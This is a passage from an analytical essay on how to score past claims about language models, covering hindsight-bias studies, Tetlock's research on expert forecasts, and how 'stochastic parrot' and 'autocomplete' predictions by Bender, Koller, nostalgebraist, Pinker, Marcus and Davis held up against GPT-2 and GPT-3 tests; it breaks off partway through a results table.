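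In the third experiment, which comes closest to a grader's job, Fischhoff asked 94 students to guess how other students, who did not know the ending, had answered. Students who had read an ending guessed that the others had given it a probability 8.7 points higher than students who had not read it guessed. So a grader who knows what GPT-4 turned out to do may overestimate what anyone could have foreseen in 2021, even with no metaphor to defend.

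### Misremembered forecasts

The students in those experiments had made no forecasts before learning the ending, but *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) studied students who had. In 1972, students at two Israeli universities gave probabilities to 15 possible results of President Nixon's visit to China, his visit to the Soviet Union, or both. One was that he would meet Mao Zedong at least once. Weeks or months later, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to recall their probabilities and to reconstruct any they had forgotten. The students then marked which events they believed had happened.

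About three-quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they thought had happened. Only 57 per cent tended to remember giving lower probabilities than they had to events they thought had not happened. The first error became more common with time, rising from 67 per cent of students after about two weeks to 84 per cent after several months.

The students' remembered forecasts moved in different directions depending on the outcome, whereas unreliable memory alone would pull extreme figures towards the middle of the scale. According to the lines that Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the median answers, a student who had given an event a 10 per cent chance would remember giving it about 58 per cent if they believed it had happened, and about 13 per cent if they believed it had not. The 58 per cent figure is rough, because few events with such low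 forecasts came about. Still, a forecaster with a memory like this would have trouble noticing surprises. The students believed that one in ten of the events they had given no chance had happened, but hardly any event they remembered giving less than a 30 per cent chance had happened.

Making a forecast did little to protect people's memory of it from hindsight bias. Other students, who had made no forecasts and reconstructed what they would have said, showed the bias about as often. Someone who says "I expected this in 2021" may be sincere, and may even have made a forecast that year, but a grader still needs to see the written forecast.

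Later attempts to repeat the 1975 work disagree about the size of the effect. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success was a study by Chen and colleagues (2021), *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, who repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people. They found an average effect of *d* = 0.60, where *d* is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within a group. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person who knew the outcome would then give a higher estimate than about 73 per cent of those who did not. Among the failures was a preregistered replication of the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil by Seda and colleagues (2025), *Hindsight Bias*. They found no significant difference, and a pooled effect of only 0.12, which would lower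 the 73 per cent to about 55. (The interval in their abstract, 0.07 to 0.37, is so lopsided around 0.12 that it may contain a misprint.)

The closest recent evidence about researchers' own results is *Does preregistration protect against hindsight bias?* (Blank, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026). The team asked 351 poster presenters at scientific conferences how expected their findings seemed afterwards. Those who had preregistered their studies found the results no more or less expected than those who had not. Rubin reports in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* that the correlation was −0.01 and that the team concluded psychologists had overestimated how general hindsight bias is.

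That may be right, but the survey can't establish it. The presenters chose whether to preregister, and those who felt that a result was expected may have in fact expected it. To measure the bias directly, the researchers would have needed to compare each presenter's memory with a probability recorded before the study. Preregistration gives an outside grader a dated document, which is useful whether or not it changes how the researcher feels about the result.

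Fischhoff and Beyth also suspected that people who forget their surprises have less reason to improve their forecasting. This is plausible, but there has been little evidence for it. In *Hindsight and Numeric Confidence*, Silverstein (2025) reports knowing of no empirical evidence that hindsight bias makes people more confident in later judgements, although psychologists had long supposed that it does.

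### Experts who were nearly right

Political experts have more at stake in their forecasts than students do. For almost 20 years, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, and he published the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. The You On AI Encyclopedia entry *Expert Political Judgment* gives the totals as 284 experts and 28,000 predictions.

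In *Expert Political judgment*, Collins describes a method in which an expert divided ten points among three possible outcomes. An expert who was fairly sure that a government would hold its position at the next election could give 1 point to it losing ground, 8 to it holding its position and 1 to it strengthening its position. These points are probabilities of 10, 80 and 10 per cent, which anyone can score once the election is over.

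Tetlock separated two qualities that the Brier score combines. *Calibration* concerns whether events given an 80 per cent chance happen about 80 per cent of the time. *Discrimination* concerns whether an expert gives different probabilities to things that happen and things that do not. Take all the forecasts in which an expert announced the same probability *p*, let *w* be their share of the total, and let *f* be the fraction of them that came true. With *b* for the fraction of all forecasts that came true, the average Brier score is

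*b*(1 − *b*) + Σ *w*(*p* − *f*)² − Σ *w*(*f* − *b*)².

The first sum is the calibration error and the second is discrimination. With three outcomes per question, exactly one in three comes true, so *b* is 1/3. Somebody who gives every outcome a one-in-three chance has no calibration error and no discrimination, and scores 0.222.

Suppose an expert always gives 80 per cent to a favourite and 10 per cent to each of the other two outcomes, and the favourite comes true half the time. That is much better than chance, but the expert is overconfident. The calibration error is 0.045 and the discrimination only 0.014, so the expert's score is about 0.253, worse than that of someone who knows nothing. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, introducing a discussion led by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, reports that many experts have difficulty beating a random guess.

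Experts often kept the view behind a failed forecast, and Tetlock catalogued their reasons. CXO Advisory's summary of his book lists bad timing, a close call and bad luck. Other experts blamed an outside shock or said they had made the right mistake. Most of these defences can sometimes be sound.

An expert who misses a deadline may say that the event is still coming and only the timing was wrong. The forecast still counts as a miss, but the underlying view may hold if the expert can explain the delay and names a new date. An expert who extends the date every time it passes has in effect set no deadline, and the same is true of a critic who keeps predicting that progress in language models is about to stop.

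An expert's claim of a close call is most convincing when the evidence for it comes from elsewhere. In Quebec's 1995 independence referendum, 50.6 per cent voted No. Somebody who had given Yes a 60 per cent chance was wrong about the winner, but the count shows that the forecast was not foolish. A claim that a language model "almost" failed a task is much harder to check, unless the test recorded how close it came.

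Experts who blame an outside shock for a failed forecast have the strongest defence when the forecast was conditional. If an expert says that a government will survive unless its leader dies, and the leader dies, the forecast no longer applies. An expert who stated no such condition should have allowed for deaths, wars and crashes in the probability. Someone who said in 2021 that "language models" could not follow a plan can blame post-training as an outside shock only if the original statement was limited to base models.

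A forecast sometimes fails only through bad luck, since about one in ten events with a 10 per cent chance should happen. It takes a large set of forecasts to distinguish bad luck from overconfidence, because a single failure is consistent with both. If "unlikely" events happen more often than forecast, the calibration error will grow.

"I made the right mistake" is a different kind of defence. An expert who overrated the Soviet threat might say that underrating it would have been far worse. This can justify the warning or the resulting policy, but it does not make the stated probability more accurate. Likewise, someone who told the public not to trust chatbots may have given good advice while underestimating what chatbots could do.

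These defences are most suspect when experts apply them only to their failures. Tetlock (1998) tested this in *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, using claims that history had nearly taken a different course. In the first study, professional observers of world politics rejected such claims when they threatened the observers' preferred explanation of the past. In the second, observers accepted similar claims when these helped defend their failed forecasts. Both tendencies were stronger in observers who scored high on a measure of need for closure and simplicity.

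In the book, Tetlock also compared experts whose forecasts had come true with experts whose forecasts had not, and the second group found the defences more convincing. If accidents are so common in politics that a failed forecast was nearly right, then many successful forecasts were nearly wrong, and the experts who made them should agree that accidents are common. The failures may really have included more close calls than the successes did, at least for any one event, but that doesn't easily explain why the same observers became more sceptical of close calls that threatened a favourite theory.

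In a stricter test, Tetlock asked some experts to state in advance how likely an outcome was if their own view was right, and how likely it was if a rival view was right. Suppose an expert is 80 per cent confident in her own view. She puts the chance that a government will collapse at 20 per cent if she is right and 60 per cent if the rival view is right. If the government then collapses, the Bayes factor is 0.2/0.6, or one-third, so her odds should fall from 4:1 to 4:3, which is a confidence of about 57 per cent. If she drops only to 75 per cent, she has made less than a quarter of the change implied by her own estimates. Tetlock found that experts who had been wrong generally changed their minds too little by this standard, and that those who had been right came closer to it.

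A grader could apply the same test to metaphors if their users had given both numbers before a result. Without those numbers, the grader can at least check whether users treat successes and failures alike. A user who says that a model passed an exam because it had seen the questions should be equally willing to ask whether a model that failed had misread the instructions or run out of space.

### One hypothesis, thirteen tests

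Even a user with a perfect memory and no pride invested in the result has to turn a general idea into a specific test. In *Crowdsourcing hypothesis tests* (Landy, Jia and colleagues, 2020), the organisers gave 15 teams of researchers five research questions, mostly about moral judgement. Up to 13 teams designed a study for each question. The organisers did not tell the teams which answer an earlier, unpublished study had supported, so that they would not design tests that favoured one answer. Some teams had contributed the original studies, and the organisers ran those designs too.

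This produced 64 designs. The organisers randomly assigned 7,500 people to different designs, then repeated the experiments with another 7,500. Different designs gave statistically significant results in opposite directions for four of the five questions in the first round and three in the second. The narrowest range of effect sizes for any question in either round was *d* = −0.37 to *d* = +0.26.

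The five hypotheses, with their average effects over both rounds, were:

| Hypothesis | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Most people admit to having automatic prejudices | *d* = 0.00 |
| An extreme first offer makes a negotiator less trusted | *d* = 0.82 |
| People morally praise those who keep working without needing the money | *d* = 0.29 |
| Doping seems worse if it breaks the sport's own rules than if it breaks the law | *d* = 0.05 |
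| People who judge by moral rules rather than consequences are happier | *r* = 0.04 |

(The last figure is a correlation, so it is on a different scale.) Only the second and third hypotheses held up across the designs. But when the organisers repeated the original studies with the original materials, all five effects appeared again over the two rounds combined. If the original researchers had only repeated their own tests, they would have confirmed all five hypotheses and not learned that three depended on the design.

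One of the original items asked people whether they "sometimes" had prejudiced feelings that they could not prevent. People agreed with it on average, but other teams' questions about prejudice did not get the same agreement. Landy and colleagues suspect that qualifiers such as "sometimes" made it easy to say yes.

Chance explains little of the disagreement. Across the 64 designs, the effects in the two rounds correlated at 0.92, so a design that gave an unusual result the first time usually did so again. No team was consistently better at finding effects. Removing the 18 designs that independent researchers rated as least informative made little difference. The organisers had recruited teams through their own professional contacts and allowed only short online surveys, which probably made the designs more alike.

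Deriving a single prediction from a metaphor is harder than what these teams did, because they started from a question that named what to compare, such as trust after an extreme offer and trust after a moderate one. Users of "autocomplete" have to choose a claim before they can design a test, so one may write logic puzzles while another sets a long programming job. If a model fails the puzzles but finishes the job, neither result alone settles whether the metaphor is accurate. However, Landy's experiments measured people's answers to questionnaires, and results from tests of language models may vary more or less than those answers did.

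The organisers also asked 141 researchers to forecast the results from the materials and sample sizes. The average forecasts correlated at 0.71 with the effects in the first round. The forecasters could also tell, to a modest extent, which designs would give larger effects for the same hypothesis, because they saw the actual questions that participants would answer. A grader would have more evidence about a metaphor if several of its users, working separately, each wrote down a test and the result they expected before anyone ran it. The spread of their answers would show how much of the prediction came from the metaphor and how much from the person using it.

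## What users of "parrot" and "autocomplete" wrote before and after

Emily Bender described tests of this kind in July 2020, eight months before the parrot paper appeared. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020), which she wrote with the computational linguist Alexander Koller, argues that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. It defines form as anything observable, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, and meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker wants to achieve with it. Most of the paper argues from principle, but it also describes tasks that such a system would fail, and Bender and Koller tried two of them on GPT-2.

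### The octopus, the bear and the sum

In the paper's main story, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at spotting statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A itself.

Bender and Koller thought the octopus might manage small talk, where a reply only has to fit the conversation. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions and asks for suggestions. The octopus has never seen rope or a coconut, so it replies with something B often said: "Cool idea, great job!" A may well accept this. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. They wrote that the octopus would give itself away at this point if the bear had not already eaten A.

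They prompted GPT-2 with A's plea about the bear, and it generated "You're not going to get away with this!" They then wrote a longer prompt in which a survivalist begins to give advice, and printed the first five continuations. One was advice to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store, and another was advice to strap the sticks to one's chest.

For the arithmetic test in Appendix B of the paper, Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals" and again printed five continuations. Four gave the answers seven, six, ten and five, and the other turned into a conversation without giving a number. They concluded that the problem was beyond the current capability of GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM" (language model).

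That clause is a commitment even without a deadline, because it is a claim that something is impossible and one clear success would refute it, although no number of failures could prove it.

### What counts as a pure language model

The appendix does not define "pure LM". The introduction defines a language model as any system trained only to predict strings, whether of characters, words or sentences, and "pure" presumably emphasizes "only". GPT-2 and the original GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, both fit this definition. ChatGPT does not, because of its post-training, so its performance on arithmetic cannot show whether the appendix was right about pure LMs.

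In 2020, the blogger Gwern Branwen gave GPT-3 several of Bender and Koller's prompts. Julian Michael's blog post *To Dissect an Octopus*, from the same year, reports that GPT-3 answered the arithmetic questions correctly and, with some coaxing, produced reasonable-sounding advice in response to the prompt about a bear.

The rest of the paper is about what pure language models can learn in principle, and it holds that the quantity of training text is irrelevant. A defender of the appendix could read "current" to mean only that no such model could do the sum in December 2019, the date of the test, which is grammatically possible but fits badly with that broader argument.

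It is also unclear whether "this problem" means one sum or arithmetic in general. A model could complete "Three plus five equals" because the sentence was in its training data. Bender and Koller dismissed memorisation because people always have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. That argument applies to arithmetic as a whole, but not to a single sum that appears in many schoolbooks. If they meant arithmetic in general, a grader would need to know which sums to test and how many the model must get right.

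A third defence is that the training text contained more than form. Colleagues had pointed out to Bender and Koller that public Java code includes unit tests, which state what a program should output for a given input. Bender and Koller agreed that a learner could get some of Java's meaning from these tests if its developers had equipped it to recognise them. One could say the same of web pages full of sums with their answers, but nobody had equipped GPT-3 to recognise sums. And if ordinary web text contains more than form, hardly any existing language model was trained on form alone, so the claim no longer applies to the models it was about.

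On the best reading, the commitment failed within months. This does little damage to the main argument, which never implied that commitment. A system could write "eight" without knowing what numbers are, just as the octopus wrote "great job" without knowing what a catapult is. To predict anything about sums, the authors had to assume that correct answers require a link to what they called the world of arithmetic, and they can drop that assumption.

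Bender and Koller planned a similar move for machine translation. Researchers had begun to build translation systems from separate texts in two languages, with no translated examples. Bender and Koller wrote that if these systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They would then infer, perhaps surprisingly, that accurate translation does not require understanding. To their credit, they published this before the result, but it means a grader can't learn much about the thesis from either good or bad translations.

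### Gwern and Greenblatt on the score

Gwern later argued in an online discussion that the parrots paper had made many falsifiable claims, nearly all of them wrong. He cited from memory prompts that language models would supposedly never complete and an octopus that eavesdropped on games, possibly chess. Another participant searched the 2021 paper and found no octopus, no games and no such prompts. The examples came from the 2020 paper, which doesn't mention chess either.

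The confusion affects the score because only Bender worked on both papers. Gebru and Bender's other 2021 coauthors relied on the 2020 argument, but none of them had made the claim about the sum.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt went through the 2020 paper's examples and concluded that only the arithmetic claim had failed. He and Gwern disagreed about most of the others.

| Task in the 2020 paper | Gwern | Greenblatt |
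|---|---|---|
| Comment on a coconut catapult | Falsified by vision and robotics systems built on text models | Not falsified if the octopus saw only trivial notes |
| Make a weapon against a bear | A badly posed question, which models answer once they know the kind of bear | Not falsified, for the same reason |
| Predict what Java programs output, after training on code alone | Would not be surprised if a model could, but wants the terms fixed | Probably true, but uninteresting |
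| Answer questions about photos, after separate training on text and photos | False | Clearly true, but uninteresting |
| Complete "Three plus five equals" | Falsified | Falsified |

Gwern pointed out that the right advice about the bear depends on its species, since people should fight back against one of the two main kinds in North America and play dead with the other. He said that models answer correctly once the question names the kind. But those models were trained on a large part of the web, while the octopus had only the messages of two islanders. Gwern replied that the paper doesn't limit those messages to trivial notes and lets the octopus listen for as long as it likes. Even so, two people could chat for years without mentioning bears. GPT-3's answer therefore shows what a learner with much more varied text can do, and doesn't settle what the octopus could do.

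The catapult argument has a similar gap. Gwern cited Flamingo, which connects a language model to a vision system, and SayCan, which uses one to control a robot. He took their success as evidence that models trained on text alone already contain a good deal of information about the visible world. That may be true, and it makes the distance between form and meaning look smaller than Bender and Koller suggested. However, the engineers had to connect the models to images or a robot, and Bender and Koller had expressly allowed in their 2020 paper that a system with such extra data could learn some meaning.

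Bender and Koller called the Java and photo tests "ridiculous", because nobody could fairly expect the systems to pass. They wanted readers to notice what was missing from the training data. Greenblatt's count matches the text better than Gwern's, but the claims that have not been refuted are about learners so restricted that hardly anyone would build them, and the only claim that clearly covered the models in use was wrong.

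### Some test, eventually

Michael thinks both sides of such disputes expect too much from the examples. The paper's main thesis is that some ability cannot be learned from form alone, and that a system trained this way would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test", but the paper doesn't specify the test. The thesis is then that for every system trained only on form, there is a test that the system fails and a competent speaker passes.

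Passing tests cannot refute this, because even if GPT-3 passes a thousand of them, *T* may be the next one. Failures can't establish it either, because a test that GPT-2 fails shows that *T* exists for GPT-2 but not that it exists for GPT-3. During the conference where the paper appeared, Koller wrote in the online chat that unrestricted communication would "eventually" expose a learner that knew only form, but he didn't say how long the conversation would have to be. Bender wrote there that the point was what the octopus's input lacked, not whether the octopus could fool A.

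To turn this into a forecast, someone would have to fix the length of the conversation, the judges and the pass mark. OpenAI ran a much easier test, asking people to tell GPT-3's news articles from real ones. They were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Michael considers the test fair but weak, because the readers could not ask questions or introduce anything new.

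His own objection to Appendix B is that it gave GPT-2 the wrong task. GPT-2 learned to continue web text, and on the web the words "Three plus five equals" may well open a scene in a story. A model that could add might still continue the story instead of giving the sum. So the wrong answers were weak evidence that GPT-2 could not add, and even weaker evidence about any other language model.

Michael also recalls a 2015 panel on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of questions meant to require common sense. Someone asked Leora Morgenstern, one of its proposers, what people should conclude if a statistical system passed. She answered, "then the WSC is not the test we thought it was." Such systems later scored above 90 per cent, and researchers found flaws that had made the questions easier than intended, so she was right about that test. But Michael points out that someone who gives the same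 answer about every test no longer learns anything from tests.

### Description or hypothesis

Bender was still using the octopus after the models had improved. The slides for her September 2023 talk, *ChatGP-why*, show the catapult, the bear and GPT-2's useless replies, six months after OpenAI released GPT-4. The octopus slides leave out the arithmetic problem. The talk also adds a thought experiment in which someone has unlimited time in the National Library of Thailand, but the staff have removed every picture and every word that isn't Thai. Bender says this person could learn Thai only by bringing in outside information. Unlike the octopus story, this one has no character like A who might notice a bad reply, so it doesn't give readers a reason to test a model's output.

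On one slide, she answered a question she had evidently been asked, about how she felt now that her predictions had come true: "Those weren't predictions, they were warnings!" She also listed developments that she and her co-authors had not predicted or noticed, including exploitative labour practices and people's enthusiasm for synthetic text. This is more candid than most retrospective accounts, and it gives up credit that her audience was offering. But a warning is still a claim about what may happen. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" had warned, for instance, that easily produced synthetic text could help extremists recruit. A grader can reasonably treat that as a forecast with a modest probability, but should not treat it as a confident one.

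Bender took the same position on the phrase itself in a May 2026 essay. She argued that "stochastic parrot" is a description, not an empirical hypothesis, so it is a mistake to call it either disproved or unfalsifiable.

The strongest form of this position compares "parrot" to "forgery". Calling a painting a forgery is a claim about who made it and how. Skilled brushwork does not refute that claim, but evidence about where the painting came from could. Similarly, if "parrot" describes a system that learned only from text, passing an exam does not disprove the description, but evidence about how engineers trained the system could.

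The 2021 phrase "stochastic parrot" can be defended as a description, but in Appendix B of their 2020 paper, Bender and Koller went from describing language models to claiming a limit on their performance. A grader can accept that the phrase was a description and still record the 2020 claim about a sum as a miss.

Bender has also remarked that a system can route arithmetic to a calculator. When it does, a right answer is not evidence of what the language model can do alone. This is a fair point about many assistants, but it does not explain GPT-3's sums in 2020, because that model had no calculator. In a system that has one, an experimenter can test the explanation by switching the calculator off and counting the errors.

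Other people have used the phrase to mean more than Bender does. *Against LLM Reductionism* notes that critics often call the models mere stochastic parrots when they mean that a model only matches patterns, rephrases material from the web or retrieves answers from a huge look-up table. The last two descriptions imply limits on what a model can do. A look-up table can't answer a question that is not in it, so a correct solution to a new problem counts against anyone who meant that. It is reasonable to call what those people inferred "disproved", though Bender is not responsible for it.

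### Seven claims under one name

Margaret Mitchell, who also co-wrote the parrot paper, defended the phrase "stochastic parrots" in a 2026 blog post by narrowing what it covers. She distinguishes language models from AI systems, the larger products that contain them, and says that AI systems are not stochastic parrots. She says a model parrots short spans that are probable continuations of the preceding text, rather than playing back whole texts.

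Bender had already made this distinction in 2020, when she and Koller wrote that language models might become important components of a system that fully understands language, so she did not need to invent it later to rescue the phrase. The distinction does conflict with Salvaggio's extension of the phrase to agents as "stochastic flocks". Anyone who uses it to exclude an agent's successes as evidence against the parrot metaphor must also exclude the agent's failures, and a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, as evidence for it.

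A post on the forum LessWrong, also from 2026, lists seven separate claims that people make with the phrase and gives a verdict on each.

| Label | What the claim says about language models | Verdict in the post |
|---|---|---|
| Markovian | They only reproduce how often tokens follow one another | Refuted |
| Unreasoning | Their internal process is not reasoning, even if the output looks right | Hard to defend now, except in versions that nothing could refute |
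| Optimisation artefact | Their skill is a brittle surface pattern that collapses on unfamiliar material | Dying |
| Frozen knowledge | They cannot revise beliefs, because training has fixed their internal numbers | Fails, at least for current systems |
| Social-normative | They cannot reason, because they cannot answer for what they say | Survives as a claim about social status, not ability |
| Teleological | They have no goals of their own | Dead if it is an empirical claim |
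| Spiritual | They lack genuine understanding, whatever they do | Impossible to refute |

The post calls the people who use the phrase a "conflationary alliance", a term from the researcher Andrew Critch. They appear to agree because they share a slogan, and a critic who loses the argument on one meaning can switch to another without saying so. The optimisation artefact row is the most useful for a grader because it contains a specific prediction, that performance should collapse on material unlike the training text.

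A reader of the post raised three objections. The first was that the 2021 paper never equated large models with Markov chains, which choose each token using only a fixed number of preceding ones. The paper described big steps from word-counting programs to modern networks, so it recognised the difference. The second was that the list left out the claim that words must connect to things in the world. This omission is serious because the catapult and bear examples rest on that claim. The third was that some of the seven claims have both a descriptive form, which evidence can refute, and a prescriptive form, which makes models incapable of language by definition. The reader suspected that sceptics had moved towards the prescriptive forms as the models improved.

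The Markovian verdict needs a further correction, because a base model with a fixed context window is a Markov chain in the strict mathematical sense. It chooses its next token using only the tokens in that window. The evidence refutes the idea that the model is a table of counted frequencies. GPT-3 had about 50,000 possible tokens and a window of 2,048, which allows roughly 10⁹⁶⁰⁰ different full windows. Almost every long passage it processes is new, so it has to generalise from other passages. Calling GPT-3 a Markov chain is therefore correct but doesn't indicate what it can do.

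### Two forecasts about text predictors

Some people who thought of the models mainly as predictors of text were more willing to make forecasts. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, did not use "autocomplete" as a slogan and took the models more seriously than most sceptics did. The post argues that making models larger mostly removes noise from abilities that small ones already have. It predicts that larger models will be "highly impactful, but banal", and not smart in any way that GPT-3 was not. They will get better at producing text that sounds like abstract reasoning, but will stay weak at it compared with their other abilities, and "little will come of it".

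One of the blogger's reasons was that, on most of the tasks in OpenAI's paper, GPT-3 did only about as well as BERT-Large, a Google model about 500 times smaller, did after some training on the task. The blogger also drew on long experience of reading samples. In one, GPT-3 began with an accurate account of a Harry Potter film, but then had the headmaster Dumbledore die and later turn up in a hospital wing. The blogger predicted that GPT-4 would still make him die and come back, just "a little less often".

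Unlike most metaphors, the Dumbledore sentence names a future system and an observable event. But the part that sounds boldest is nearly certain to come true. If a model makes such a mistake once in a thousand stories, the probability of at least one in 5,000 stories is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99 per cent. The informative part is "a little less often", and scoring it would require counting both models' errors on the same prompts.

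The prediction about abstract reasoning held up less well. By 2026, language models were doing well in mathematics contests and contributing to research mathematics. These models had extensive post-training, while the post was about size, so their success is limited evidence about size alone. But that doesn't make the broader expectation right, because the post was describing "the larger language models of the future" and what people would get from them.

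Janus, who later proposed the simulator comparison, had pointed out a weakness in the forecast when commenting on the post. Even if larger models only make fewer mistakes of the same kind, they can go from useless to reliable on long tasks. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and one bad step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will finish about 3 times in 100,000. At 99 per cent per step it will finish 37 per cent of the time, and at 99.9 per cent, 90 per cent of the time. nostalgebraist had not thought of this argument before and accepted that it would apply to some tasks. The "noise" picture may therefore have been roughly right about how models improve but still led to the wrong expectation about what they could do.

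The post's retractions are only partly usable. nostalgebraist wrote it in July 2021 and published it that November, noting that they no longer fully supported some of its claims. Dated additions identify a few of these. One corrects the draft's claim that nobody had a way to know the abilities of GPT-style models, since a method for drawing them out already existed. Another cites early results in which some abilities appeared suddenly at large sizes, contrary to the draft. No addition withdraws the line about abstract reasoning or the one about GPT-4. In the comments, nostalgebraist defended the line about abstract reasoning and said that Codex, OpenAI's programming model, had not changed much. A grader should therefore count both lines, but as tentative statements.

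A later post on nostalgebraist's Tumblr blog, *gpt-4 prediction*, written in late 2022 after the release of ChatGPT, is closer to a proper forecast. The blogger had considered predicting that GPT-4 would not understand Morse code, which no earlier GPT model could do, but decided that such guesses were frivolous because nobody knew which ability would come next. The blogger instead predicted that GPT-4 would not be very useful, and that for at least a year after its commercial release, businesses would use it about as much as GPT-3 and for roughly the same kinds of work.

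nostalgebraist did not define this precisely in the post, but added a test at the end. OpenAI expected its revenue to grow dramatically in 2023 and 2024, and nostalgebraist wrote that, except in a few edge cases, either that projection or the prediction would come true, "but not both". Revenue did grow dramatically, so the prediction failed this test. The part about kinds of work is harder to score. The post's examples of fundamentally new uses were writing publishable novels and doing all the tasks of a junior programmer, and GPT-4 was not doing either reliably within a year. Revenue measures how much people paid, and much of it came from individual subscribers, whom the post hardly discussed.

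The psychologist Steven Pinker made the other statement in 2022, in a debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson on Aaronson's blog, Shtetl-Optimized. He called GPT-3 "fundamentally a text extrapolator". He argued that people use language to express and perceive intentions, and that GPT-3 had no way to do either. He said this was why people were not relying on it for their email, articles or legal briefs, except to show off how well it could imitate them.

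Pinker's claim was already too strong as a description of 2022, since nostalgebraist wrote that year about companies that used GPT-3 for marketing copy. His explanation also implied that people would not use such programs for real writing until someone had worked out how to represent intentions. ChatGPT appeared a few months later, and many people were soon using it for email and articles. In September 2023 even Bender listed short writing such as email and press releases among the uses that might meet her criteria, though she asked whether they were worth the environmental and social harm. The human ratings used in post-training did not involve the explicit theory of intentions that Pinker had said was necessary, though his defenders could say that this training had given the models something like access to a user's intentions.

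Pinker's forecast was more cautious. Scott Alexander had claimed that each new GPT model would avoid the blunders that Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had found in the one before. Pinker wrote, "Perhaps, though I doubt it," and added that even if Alexander was right, this would not show that human language works like GPT or that the models were approaching general intelligence. He also admitted that the models had already shown his intuitions about what a network of that size could do to be wrong.

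## Published lists of failures

Pinker and Alexander argued about blunders taken from two lists. Gary Marcus published the first in a January 2020 essay on GPT-2, and he and Ernest Davis published a longer one on GPT-3 that August. Taken literally, each list recorded only what a single model had done with certain prompts. Many readers took the lists as claims about what such models could never do, a reading Marcus has objected to since 2022. A grader therefore has to work out both what the test results show and what Marcus had committed himself to.

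### Trophies, cookies and grape juice

Marcus typed the beginnings of sentences and let GPT-2 finish them. GPT-2 gave five as the total when one trophy was added to two, and 24 as the number of cookies on four plates that held one each. It wrote that a speaker who had grown up in Hamburg was fluent in English. When a water bottle broke and all the water came out, it wrote that six to eight drops of beer remained.

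Alexander later reprinted most of these examples in *My Bet*, along with Marcus's conclusion. Marcus had called GPT-2 "a monumental experiment in Locke's hypothesis, and so far it has failed". The hypothesis, named after the philosopher John Locke, is that a mind can start as a blank slate and learn everything from experience. Marcus thought it was time to consider investing in different approaches, which is advice about research. His conclusion doesn't name any task that GPT-3 would fail, and "so far" leaves room for a later model to do better.

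Marcus and Davis (2020) published the results of 157 tests in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. OpenAI had not given them access to GPT-3, so Douglas Summers-Stay, who had it, ran the tests for them. He tried nearly all of the about 80 distinct prompts at two settings, which differed mainly in *temperature*, which controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token. Summers-Stay preferred 0.7, at which the model sometimes picks less probable ones.

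Marcus and Davis marked 71 of the continuations as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed. One of the failures was "You are now dead", GPT-3's continuation of a story in which somebody with a bad cold absentmindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it.

Marcus and Davis chose hard prompts on purpose. They first tried them on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on some version of GPT-3, and dropped every prompt that the game handled reasonably, without keeping a record of those. They wrote that the totals were "essentially meaningless" and firmly discouraged researchers from using the list to measure progress.

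An example with invented numbers shows why they were right about the totals. Suppose GPT-3 fails 36 of the 80 prompts on the list and would have passed every prompt that Marcus and Davis dropped. If they dropped 80, it would have failed 36 of the 160 prompts they wrote, or 22.5 per cent. If they dropped 720, it would have failed 36 of 800, or 4.5 per cent. The filter also kept some prompts only because the game happened to fail them when they were tried, since a model's answers vary from one run to the next. GPT-3 could pass those prompts on the next try without being any better than the game.

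The marking was also open to dispute. In one prompt, a diner who has no spoon tries to drink soup using a pair of eyeglasses. GPT-3 had the diner ask a neighbour to share his spoon, and Marcus and Davis marked this as a failure because nobody does that in a restaurant. Critics replied that nobody drinks soup with eyeglasses either, so a strange continuation suits the story. As with Bender and Koller's sum, a bad continuation may mean that the model could not solve the problem, or only that it was writing fiction.

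### The retests

In June 2022 Alexander gave nine of the GPT-2 prompts to a newer version of GPT-3. He counted between five and seven right answers, depending on how strict the grading was. He then tried six prompts that the 2020 version had failed. He marked four answers as right and gave half a mark for a story about a lawyer who goes to court in a bathing suit, for a total of 4.5 out of 6.

Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, responded by rerunning the whole list without the repeats. They counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers from 80 prompts, so the success rate had risen only from 45 to 50 per cent. They agreed that bizarre answers had become rarer, but the model had got worse on some prompts. Asked how many frogs are on a log if six sit on it, two leave and three join, it correctly answered seven in 2020 but five in 2022. They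 pointed out that Alexander could not have noticed such a decline because he had retested only failures.

The 2020 results also support this objection. Two of Alexander's six prompts, one about moving a dining table through a doorway and one about stirring lemonade with a cigarette, appear there twice. GPT-3 failed each of them at one setting and passed it at the other. So GPT-3 could already get right at least two of the four prompts that Alexander counted as newly solved.

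Davis and Marcus's own comparison has a flaw that works in the other direction. Their figure for 2020 combines the two settings, while the 2022 run used only a temperature of 0.7. Twenty prompts near the start of the list, all about biology or physical objects, went through both of the 2020 settings and the 2022 run. Marcus and Davis's verdicts on them give these counts:

| Run | Successes out of 20 |
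|---|---|
| 2020, temperature 0 | 13 |
| 2020, temperature 0.7 | 2 |
| 2022, temperature 0.7 | 8 |

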